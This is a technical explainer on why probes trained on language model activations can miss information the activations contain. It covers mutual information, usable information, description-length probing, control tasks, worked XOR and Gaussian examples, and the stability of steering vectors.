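# Why a classifier can fail to extract information that a model's activations contain

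## What does it mean for information to be present, and for a classifier to extract it?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's activations, without changing the network. They use it to find out whether the activations carry information about some property of the input or of the network's behaviour. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers in the early 2000s began using recordings of brain activity to predict what a person was looking at. Several groups began applying the method to artificial networks in 2016.

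If a probe predicts well, we can conclude at least that the information is present. If it does little better than guessing, the network may lack the information, or it may have the information but in a form that this classifier could not extract with this training data. Other variation in the activations may also have obscured it. Telling whether the information is missing or just not extracted requires care with words such as "encode", "contain" and "know", which authors use to mean several different things.

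### A running example

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation. Suppose the activation has 4,096 numbers, which is common for models with about eight billion parameters, and the property of interest is whether a customer's message is a complaint. Most current language models process text from left to right, so only the activation at the last token can reflect the whole message. The data for a probe therefore consist of the last token's activation from one chosen layer for each message, along with a yes/no label from a human annotator.

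The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight, adds the products, and outputs "yes" when the sum exceeds a threshold. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the sum measures how far along that direction an activation lies. A probe can also be a small neural network, which can combine the numbers in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

Accuracy, the share of messages that the probe labels correctly, depends on the threshold and on how common complaints are. If 65 of every 100 messages are not complaints, a probe that always outputs "no" is 65% accurate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common complaints are. It is the probability that a randomly chosen complaint scores higher than a randomly chosen non-complaint, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

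The choice of baseline can change how we interpret a probe's accuracy. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) used probes to predict, from a model's activations at the prompt, which ingredients the model would leave out of a dish. Every probe beat the 65.0% accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The study also set a stricter baseline, which a probe must beat to count as carrying information about the particular dish. The best probe, at 83.8% accuracy, beat this baseline by only 6.4 points. Asking the model directly gave 87.8% accuracy, so the probes did not capture everything the model could work out from the same prompt.

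Accuracy and AUROC are informative only when measured on messages outside the training set. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit any yes/no labelling of 2,000 messages, even a random one, provided the activation vectors are linearly independent. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give the same warning about brain recordings. They add that a classifier that tells one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog shows only that the two photographs evoke different responses. Showing that a brain region separates cats from dogs requires testing the classifier on photographs of other cats and dogs.

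### Four claims that often run together

Suppose a paper reports that a model's activations "encode" whether a message is a complaint. That could mean any of the following:

1. The label depends statistically on the activations. The information is present.
2. Some classifier of a stated kind could predict the label from the activations. The information is extractable by classifiers of that kind.
3. A classifier trained on the data at hand does predict the label on new messages. Somebody has extracted the information.
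4. The model itself uses the information in producing its output.

Presence is the easiest to establish. One successful probe of any kind is enough, and a mathematical argument about the network can establish it without a probe. Extractability depends on the family of classifiers and the amount of data, so claims about it make little sense unless they name both. A successful probe proves extractability for its own family. A single low score doesn't disprove it, because a researcher must also show that training came close to the best classifier in the family. To determine whether a particular probe has extracted the information, a researcher can compare its accuracy or AUROC on new messages with a suitable baseline. Extraction implies extractability, and extractability implies presence, but the reverse implications don't hold.

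A probe measures whether information is available in an activation, not whether the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this distinction between availability and causal effect as well established. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) say that researchers should change the activation and see whether the output changes in the corresponding way before claiming that the model uses the information. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment in which probes recovered a property that the experimenters had inserted at random into half of the inputs, which suggests that a probe can succeed on something irrelevant to the network's task.

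A classifier can extract information from a model's activations that the model's output does not reflect. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear classifier on final-layer activations from trials where a model had given the wrong candidate answer. The classifier picked the right answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

Philosophers have proposed similar criteria. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A street map carries information about the ink used to print it as well as about the streets, but someone navigating by it needs only the information about the streets.

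### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Claude Shannon's mutual information makes the idea of presence exact. It builds on entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. A label that is "yes" half the time has an entropy of one bit. Write Y for the label and X for the activation. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation, and the mutual information is the difference:

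I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Yetman's example of mutual information is that knowing whether there is smoke reduces the uncertainty about whether there is fire. For the complaints, suppose the activation let an ideal observer be 90% sure of the label every time, and the observer was right 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty would be 0.47 bits and the mutual information 0.53 bits. If both figures were 60%, the mutual information would be 0.03 bits. Mutual information is zero only when the activation and the label are independent.

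Mutual information is defined without reference to a probe. It depends on the true joint distribution of activations and labels, which nobody knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) therefore describes it as an upper limit and says that anyone with imperfect knowledge of the distribution can recover only part of it.

According to the data-processing inequality, no computation on a variable can increase the information it carries about something else. Since a language model computes its activations from the text, the activations cannot hold more information about the label than the text does.

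In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed that the activations BERT, an older language model, produces for a whole sentence contain exactly as much information about any label as the sentence itself. They assumed only that no two sentences ever produce exactly the same vectors, which means a function exists that recovers the sentence from its vectors. Neither computing the vectors from the sentence nor recovering the sentence from the vectors can add information, so both must contain the same amount.

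In 2020 the assumption rested on an informal argument. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of it for left-to-right transformers, the design behind most current language models. They showed that, given random initial weights and ordinary gradient training, the probability that two different prompts share the same last-token activation is zero. They also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, around five billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model they tested. Their algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error from the activations at every position in one layer of GPT-2, a small early model. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2's last layer and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly, compared with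 66.9% with a less extensive search. Both methods run the model on candidate inputs until the activations match, whereas a linear classifier only computes a weighted sum of the activations.

These results cover only information in the prompt. If the wording leaves it unclear whether a message is a complaint, so does the activation. The activation at an early token can reflect only the words up to that point. The activations for two different prompts may also differ only slightly. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the closest pair of prompts lay 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. Mutual information counts such a small difference in full, although a little noise would erase it.

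### Ease of extraction

Any property that the text settles is therefore almost certain to be present in the activations. This applies to whether the text is a complaint, how many commas it has and what the third letter of its fifth word is, and it applies at the first layer as much as at the thirtieth. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that searching for syntax in BERT's vectors is "nonsensical" if the aim is only to show that it is present. They urged researchers to study ease of extraction instead, but didn't offer a way to measure it. Later work introduced formal measures of usable information, which count only what a given kind of classifier, or a learner with a given amount of data, can recover. By these measures, processing can help, because a layer that rearranges the information it receives may make more of it available to a probe with few training examples.

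Neuroscientists already knew of this problem, which they call "decoding from the retina". All visual information about a cat passes through the retina, so a powerful enough classifier could identify cats from retinal activity, but nobody would conclude that the retina recognises cats. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the retina's response patterns for cats and dogs as "hopelessly entangled". If a linear classifier can separate the two categories in some later region, the processing in between has changed the format of the information. A single neuron that receives enough of that region's signals could compute the same weighted sum as the classifier, so neuroscientists sometimes call linearly decodable information "explicit".

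The term also applies to language models, but most of the transformations between a model's layers are nonlinear, as Ivanova and colleagues point out. So a later layer may well use information that a linear probe misses.

### Why a failed probe is weak evidence of absence

A probe's success and its failure do not weigh the same. If the probe outputs probabilities, one can compute its cross-entropy, which is its average surprise at the true labels. The cross-entropy is never smaller than H(Y | X), and the excess measures how far the probe's probabilities lie from the true ones. It follows that

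I(X; Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy of the probe

A good probe puts a floor under the information. A bad probe gives a low floor, perhaps one below zero, and no ceiling.

In some of Pimentel and colleagues' experiments, the estimate was demonstrably wrong. They trained neural-network probes to predict a word's part of speech, once from its BERT vector and once from its fastText vector, which depends only on the word and not on its context. Since the BERT vector in principle identifies the word, it must hold at least as much information about the part of speech. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimate was higher for fastText. For Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe left 0.23, even though each figure came from the best of fifty trained models. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set. The effect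 can be more drastic with very few labelled examples. Pimentel and Cotterell found that a probe with access to BERT's vectors then overfitted and did worse than a simple distribution over the labels that ignored the vectors.

More training data will not help if no classifier in the chosen family can extract the information well. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations from before the model had written anything to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B, at its high reasoning setting, would solve a problem by majority vote over five attempts. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64, and a small neural network had 0.76. The network was little or no better at predicting success under standard decoding, so a linear probe does not always perform this much worse.

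The definition of the label can matter even more, as studies of the board game Othello show. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that a nonlinear probe could accurately predict the contents of each square from the activations of a small transformer trained to produce legal moves, while linear probes did poorly. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes were 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player at each move, and linear probes could then read the board. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), accuracy with these labels rises with depth from 90.8% to 99.5%. The activations had contained the information about colour all along, but linear probes for black and white did poorly because the players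 alternate, so a direction that represents "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next.

A probe on a later layer can show that a probe on an earlier layer missed information that was present. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to identify the input token from its activation. Their accuracy fell towards the middle of the network and then partly recovered. In a left-to-right model, positions before a token have no access to it, so information about the token can reach later layers at its position only through the middle-layer activation there. Any information the later probes regained, beyond what can be inferred from the preceding words, must therefore have been present in the middle layers.

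*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) studies Cloe, a model converted so that its weights take only three values. A linear probe for the correct option on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test, reached 26.19% on Cloe's final-layer activations, where chance is 25%, and 43.76% on those of the original model. The paper concludes that the specialist information is "substantially absent" from Cloe. The comparison does show that the conversion changed something, but the researchers had checked their probe beforehand only on artificial data in which the answer was either linearly encoded or missing. That check could not show whether the probe would miss an answer encoded in some other way. The results therefore support only the narrower conclusion that this linear probe, with this training data, could not extract the answer from Cloe's last layer. The conversion may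 have destroyed the information or only changed how it is encoded.

Several things can keep a probe from extracting information that is present:

- The classes differ on average along a stable direction, but noise spreads the scores so widely that they overlap.
- The activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the probe does not correct for it.
- The training set is too small for the number of weights that the probe has to fit.
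- The scores rank the examples well, but the threshold is in the wrong place or the data have changed since training.
- The code is nonlinear, so no single direction separates the classes.
- Other features overlap with the direction of interest and disturb the score.

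## How is the gap between presence and extraction measured?

Mutual information measures how much information is present in the activations, and a probe's log loss on new messages measures how much the probe has extracted. To explain the gap, we also need to know how much the best classifier of a given kind could extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines such a quantity by changing one part of Shannon's definition.

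### Usable information

Shannon's H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who can carry out any computation on the activation. Xu and colleagues restrict this observer to a family V of classifiers, for example all linear probes. A classifier f in the family turns an activation x into a probability f[x](y) for each label y. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average log loss (the cross-entropy of the previous section) that the family can reach:

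H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

H_V(Y) is the lowest loss when the classifier does not see the activation. The usable information, or V-information, is the drop in loss once it does:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The family V must include classifiers that ignore the activation, so the usable information is never negative. A linear probe can ignore the activation by setting its weights to zero. Ordinary probes can always learn the overall share of complaints, so for them H_V(Y) equals H(Y), and a larger family therefore has at least as much usable information as any smaller family it contains. If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals the mutual information.

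Suppose a trained probe has an average log loss of L on new messages. Its shortfall then has two parts:

I(X; Y) − [H(Y) − L] = [I(X; Y) − I_V(X → Y)] + [L − H_V(Y | X)]

The difference between mutual and usable information is the information that no classifier of the chosen form can extract, however much training data it has. Imperfect training accounts for the difference between L and H_V(Y | X), so more examples or better optimisation may reduce it. Researchers can measure only L directly and have to estimate the other quantities by training other probes.

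Xu and colleagues proved that the lowest loss on a sample gives a reliable estimate of usable information if the family of predictors is simple enough, with an error that typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The guarantee can be very loose. For linear regression with inputs, labels and weights of length at most 1, their bound on the error is about 1.0 bit at 2,000 examples and 90% confidence, but the usable information cannot exceed 0.72 bits. In practice, researchers measure the loss on held-out examples instead.

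*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), for example, uses the measure because bits give many different comparisons a common scale. The paper also describes a version for single examples, which can be negative. A polite complaint that the classifier confidently takes for praise would have a negative value, since the classifier would have done better to ignore the activation.

### The XOR calculation

In a toy example, the activation consists of two independent fair bits, and the label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. Each of the four combinations of bits has probability one quarter.

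| First bit | Second bit | Label | Score of one linear probe | Hidden unit a | Hidden unit b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two bits together settle the label, so the Shannon information is 1 bit. Either bit alone leaves the odds at fifty-fifty.

A linear probe that outputs probabilities computes p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c), where σ is the logistic function. The derivatives of its average loss with respect to w₁, w₂ and c are proportional to the averages of (p − y)x₁, (p − y)x₂ and p − y. When w₁, w₂ and c are all zero, p is always ½. Since ½ − y averages to zero both over all four cases and over the two cases in which a given bit is 1, all three derivatives are zero. The loss is convex in the weights, so this is its minimum. The best linear probe therefore always outputs 50% and has a loss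 of 1 bit, so the usable information is 0.

Accuracy makes the linear probe in the table look better than its loss or AUROC does. With weights of 2 and a constant of −1, the probe's score has the right sign in three cases out of four, so it is 75% accurate. But because the probe is linear, its scores in the top and bottom rows must add up to the same total as its scores in the middle rows, and this forces a score of 3 in the last row. There it assigns 95% probability to the wrong label. Its average loss is 1.44 bits, worse than guessing, and its AUROC is 0.5, as it is for every linear probe on this problem.

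A network with two hidden units, a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), solves the problem because a − 2b equals the label in every row. Subtracting ½ and multiplying by larger and larger numbers drives the loss towards zero, so the usable information for such networks is 1 bit.

### Why computation can raise usable information

A linear probe that receives a and b instead of the original bits can also extract the full bit of information about the label. But a and b carry less information about the input. They have the same values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so only 1.5 of the input's 2 bits remain. The computation discarded Shannon information but raised the usable information about the label from 0 to 1 bit, because it performed a step that the linear probe could not.

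Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so the encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, but a language classifier can use only the plain text. They describe this gain from decryption as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because computing a feature only makes existing information more usable and doesn't create any. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information and still holds.

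In *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) trained linear probes to recognise 76 spoken words from the activations of XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers. The estimated information peaked in the middle layers, although the true mutual information cannot increase with depth. They also fine-tuned all the layers above each activation, in effect using the rest of the network as the probe. The estimates were higher than with the linear probes, which had therefore missed some of the information in the activations.

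### Accuracy gaps and margins

The easiest way to check whether a classifier's form limits what it can extract is to train a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the same activations and subtract one score from the other, as with the two probes on GPT-OSS-20B in the previous section. Billa (2026) calls the difference in accuracy the "probe gap" in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.22 for sums such as "2 + 5 =" (90.4% against 68.6%) and 0.72 for prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" (100% against 28.0%).

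Billa's linear figure comes from the logit lens rather than a trained probe. The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate activation and checks whether the right token ranks first. A concept could be perfectly linear and still score low if the output matrix does not map its direction at that layer to the right token. The nonlinear figure comes from a small network with about 2.4 million weights, trained on 80% of the 564 geography prompts. The formula for its accuracy averages over all the prompts, including those used for training, so if the evaluation followed the formula, some of the gap may be due to memorisation. Comparing the network with a trained linear probe, both scored on held-out capitals, would isolate the effect of nonlinearity. Such an effect is possible because trained networks do contain nonlinear codes, such as the circular ones for days of the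 week and spiral ones for numbers that Lee and colleagues list.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to the number of bits. Choi and colleagues proved bounds relating the two. For two equally common classes and an accuracy of 75%, the estimated information must be below 0.75 bits, and it can't be below −1.41 bits if the probe always gives the true label a probability of at least 1%. The XOR probe, at −0.44 bits, is well inside this range. Choi and colleagues consider extreme cases unlikely in practice and suspect that accuracy is usually a good surrogate, but they recommend log loss on theoretical grounds.

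They also used a linear probe's margin to bound the error in its estimate. Suppose the two classes are equally common and a linear probe separates them perfectly, with the right label's score always exceeding the wrong one's by at least d. The loss on any example is at most ln(1 + e^(−d)) nats, which is less than e^(−d), so the estimate is within e^(−d) nats of the true information. Since 1 bit is about 0.69 nats, the error is at most 0.53 bits when d = 1 and 0.01 bits when d = 5.

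The margin d is in units of the probe's score, so doubling the weights doubles it. If the classes are perfectly separable, a probe with no limit on its weights can have an error arbitrarily close to zero. The bound is useful in practice when something keeps the weights small, such as a penalty during training, because classes that lie further apart need smaller weights to reach the same d. The bound does not apply to classes whose scores overlap.

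### Description length

Usable information is about the best classifier in a family, however many examples it takes to find it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, wanted a measure that includes the effort. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, while Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both of them had the same trained probe, each label would cost −log₂ p(y | x) bits, and the total would be the probe's summed log loss. But Bob does not have the probe, so the message has to pay for that as well. There are two ways to do this:

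- In the variational code, Alice sends the weights too. The code length is KL(β‖α) plus the expected log loss, where α is a distribution over weights that they agreed on beforehand and β is the distribution after training. Weights that need little precision cost little.
- In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels at full price, and both of them train the same probe on these. She uses that probe to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The code is short if the probe learns from few examples.

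Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained one probe to predict each word's part of speech and another to predict a tag drawn at random for each word in the vocabulary. At the embedding layer, where a word's vector does not depend on its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the variational code needed 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. At the next layer, it needed 470 kilobits for the random tags and 85 for the real ones.

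The variational method also prunes units that the probe does not need. The probe began with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers. At the embedding layer, 33 and 49 remained for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random tags. Accuracy at this layer ranked the real and random tags in the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. Code length also showed a clearer difference between ELMo and a version of it with random weights above the embeddings. At the first layer above the embeddings, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo and 95.7% for the random version, but the code for the random version was 31% longer.

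*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still presents these two codes as the standard ones for neural networks. Using them still requires choosing a family of probes, as Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing*. They regard description length and V-information as complementary, which seems right for a failing probe. A property may have high usable information but a long code. A probe trained on 200 labelled messages could then fail where one trained on 200,000 would succeed.

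### Conditional probing

Researchers often want to know what information a layer adds to a simpler baseline, such as the vectors of the individual words. They usually train a probe on each and subtract the baseline probe's performance from the layer probe's. Hewitt and colleagues show how this can mislead. If a layer encoded part of speech only for words whose part of speech is ambiguous, a probe on the layer would do worse than a probe on the word vectors, because few words are ambiguous. The difference would be negative even though the layer holds exactly the information that the word vectors lack.

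Their remedy is to give the probe both. They train one probe on the baseline B joined to the activation, and another on B joined to a vector of zeros. With log loss as the score, the difference estimates

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X)

With plain subtraction, ELMo's first contextual layer added 0.20 bits about part of speech to the embeddings, and its second layer added 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline between the layers came from the fading of information the embeddings already contained. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer model, part-of-speech information that was not in the embeddings also stayed usable into much deeper layers than plain subtraction suggested. Conditioning did not change the pattern for sentiment or for names of people and places.

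The choice of probe family also matters when measuring conditional information. If the baseline is the first input bit of the XOR and the activation is the second, the conditional Shannon information is 1 bit, but a linear probe that receives both bits can use none of it.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

All of these measures allow for stronger probes, but a stronger probe's success may come from its own training rather than from any structure in the activations. If an activation identifies its input, a large enough classifier with enough data can learn any function of that input.

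Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the random tags that Voita and Titov later used. They assign each word in the vocabulary one of 45 parts of speech at random, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence. The model's training could not have organised the activations around these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

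On ELMo's first contextual layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags but far better at memorising random ones. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units lowered accuracy on the real tags only to 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6 points. Dropout, the usual way to constrain such probes, did not improve selectivity.

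*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. For a property of whole messages, this description is incomplete, because the random labels must follow something that recurs in the test data, as words do. If every message got its own random label, no probe of any size could predict the labels of new messages better than chance, and selectivity would equal accuracy minus chance.

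*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position. Its probes predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so position alone could help a probe predict success. One control measures how much it could help by giving all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, similar to a permutation test. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

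Pimentel and colleagues rejected the reasoning behind selectivity. They argued that, in terms of information, learning the task is no different from finding that the activations encode it, so one should always use the most accurate probe available. They also asked why a probe should be penalised for memorising, when knowing a language involves a great deal of memorising. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns the tag that the word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new.

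*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a different difficulty. Its probe, which works by prompting the model itself, reached 74.48% on a control task, less than 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the worst probe in the study by selectivity, but the study's other tests had pointed the opposite way. The researchers came to doubt that success on a control task must be due to the probe alone. Their doubt seems justified, because activations also contain information about a word's identity, and some layers make it easier to extract than others. Hewitt and Liang found slightly lower accuracy on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0), and suggested that word identity was harder to extract from the second layer. Selectivity thus depends on both the probe and the activations.

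### Weak or strong probes?

Some of the dispute disappears once each side states what it wants to measure. Strong probes give the better estimate of Shannon information, but Pimentel and colleagues themselves showed that this amount is known in advance for any property that the text determines. Weak probes test whether the information has a simple form, but they can miss some of it. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, Hewitt and Liang's one-layer network reached 92.3% and their simplest probe 89.0%, and they accepted that the simpler probe could not extract some of this information.

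The objection that a stronger probe may learn the task itself matters little to someone whose probe has failed. If the stronger probe predicts the labels of new messages, it has extracted the information either way. The objection does matter for claims about how the model organises information. Researchers have not agreed on which family of probes to use for such claims, or on whether to judge simplicity by the number of weights, the form of the function or the amount of training data. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately leave the choice open and treat the family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property.

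*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe measuring how much information a component of the model could use should have exactly the same form as that component. At the final layer, the next step is a linear map, so the probe is linear. Inside the network, the paper bases its probe on the attention head, the part of a transformer that brings together information from different words. The probe has the same two weight matrices as a head, newly initialised, and computes an attention weight for each pair of words. The probability of a grammatical tree is the product of the weights along its edges, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees.

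This attention probe, trained on BERT's activations for English sentences, extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about the tree. That is 90%, but the estimate of the total came from a deep network that may itself have missed some information. A more constrained probe, which used one matrix in both roles, recovered at most 23 bits from any of the three trained models. The attention probe did not come close to these results on an untrained model. The researchers then replaced their probe with BERT's own attention heads, using the weights BERT had learned. None produced anything closely resembling the trees. BERT may split this computation across several heads, or it may not use most of this information.

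## Why can a direction be stable and still classify badly?

Suppose a researcher subtracts the average activation of 500 ordinary messages from the average activation of 500 complaints, repeats this with 1,000 new messages, and gets almost the same direction. This shows that the averages are precise, but the direction may still separate complaints from other messages poorly, because separation depends on how widely individual messages scatter around the averages. More data makes the averages more precise but doesn't reduce the scatter.

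### Two Gaussian classes

In a simple model, complaints and other messages are equally common, and the activations of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around the class mean, with the same standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. Δ is the difference between the two true means, ‖Δ‖ is its length, and D = ‖Δ‖/σ is the separation.

Projecting the activations on Δ turns each class into a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the two peaks are ‖Δ‖ apart. The best threshold lies midway, D/2 standard deviations from each peak. The share of messages on the right side of it is

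accuracy = Φ(D/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For the AUROC, take a random complaint and a random other message. The difference between their scores has mean ‖Δ‖ and standard deviation √2·σ, so the complaint scores higher with probability

AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

No other classifier, linear or not, can do better in this model, because the odds that a message is a complaint depend only on its score along Δ.

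Now suppose we estimate Δ from n labelled messages, half in each class. The average of n/2 activations has a variance of 2σ²/n in each dimension, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 4σ²/n. Over d dimensions, the error has a squared length of about 4dσ²/n. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any fixed direction (with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 1/64 in size). By Pythagoras, the squared length of the estimate is therefore about ‖Δ‖² + 4dσ²/n, of which ‖Δ‖² comes from the true difference. Dividing by σ² gives the squared cosine between the estimated and the true direction:

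cos² ≈ D²/(D² + 4d/n)

The cosine between the estimated and true directions tends to 1 as n grows, whereas accuracy and AUROC along the true direction do not depend on n. Two estimates from separate samples have errors that are also nearly at right angles to each other, so the cosine between the estimates is about D²/(D² + 4d/n), without the square root. The accuracy along an estimated direction is Φ(D·cos/2), where cos is its cosine with the true direction, because the distance between the means along the estimated direction shrinks by a factor of cos while the scatter remains σ.

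For d = 4,096 and D = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Labelled messages (n) | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two separate estimates | Accuracy on new messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

With 1,000 messages, the estimated direction is mostly noise and the probe is hardly better than chance. More messages reduce the noise, but accuracy levels off at 0.60 and AUROC at 0.64. With a million messages, the difference between the class averages along the true direction is 250 times its standard error, but 40% of messages still fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The mutual information between activation and label is about 0.04 bits out of a possible 1.

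In a real language model, the scatter comes from everything else that differs between messages, such as topic, length and tone, rather than from random noise. A more complex classifier could in principle take some of these differences into account, so Φ(D/2) is a limit on the score along Δ, but not necessarily on every classifier.

### Unequal variance makes stability cheap

The model needs so many examples because noise disturbs the estimate equally in all 4,096 dimensions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), for example, reports an effective dimensionality below 100 for activations with 8,192 dimensions.

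If T is the total variance within a class, summed over all dimensions, then T takes the place of dσ², and the cosine between two separate estimates is about

‖Δ‖²/(‖Δ‖² + 4T/n)

Let the total variance T be 200, of which 100 lies along Δ, and let ‖Δ‖ be 5. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives 25/(25 + 0.8), or 0.97. The true figure is slightly higher, about 0.98, because noise along Δ changes the estimate's length but not its direction. The equal-variance model would need about two million examples to reach 0.97. Yet the standard deviation along Δ is 10, so D is again 0.5 and the accuracy along Δ is again 0.60. For a given Δ, stability depends on the total variance and the number of examples, but accuracy along Δ depends only on the variance in that direction. If the scatter along Δ is correlated with scatter in other directions, a classifier that corrects for the covariance may beat 0.60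 by using a different direction.

The direction that classifies best may also be less stable than the mean difference. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained each of its 150 probes five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time. Between the two least similar of the five versions, the median cosine was 0.99 for the mean difference but only 0.82 and 0.84 for the probes' weights in the two models. Any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their examples, which inflates these cosines. If the examples were independent, the 0.99 would correspond to about 0.96 between separate samples. The mean difference would still be very stable, but it takes no account of how much the classes overlap, whereas the probes' weights were trained to classify.

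### Stable steering vectors and overlapping classes

Research on steering vectors has produced many stable directions along which the classes overlap. Researchers add a steering vector, usually a mean difference, to a model's activations during text generation to shift its behaviour. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed such vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions. In each question, one answer matches a behaviour, such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars in a week, and the other does not. They ran the model with each answer appended and averaged the differences between the two activations at layer 13.

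When Braun and colleagues resampled the questions, vectors computed from 200 to 500 of them were almost identical, with cosines above 0.99. But adding the vector made the matching answer less likely relative to the other one for about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. When they projected the activations on the mean difference, the two classes formed separate clusters in datasets that were easy to steer and overlapped in those that were hard. Their measure of separation, d′, is the same as D except that it averages the variances of the two classes. Datasets with a higher d′ tended to have larger steering effects and fewer shifts in the wrong direction.

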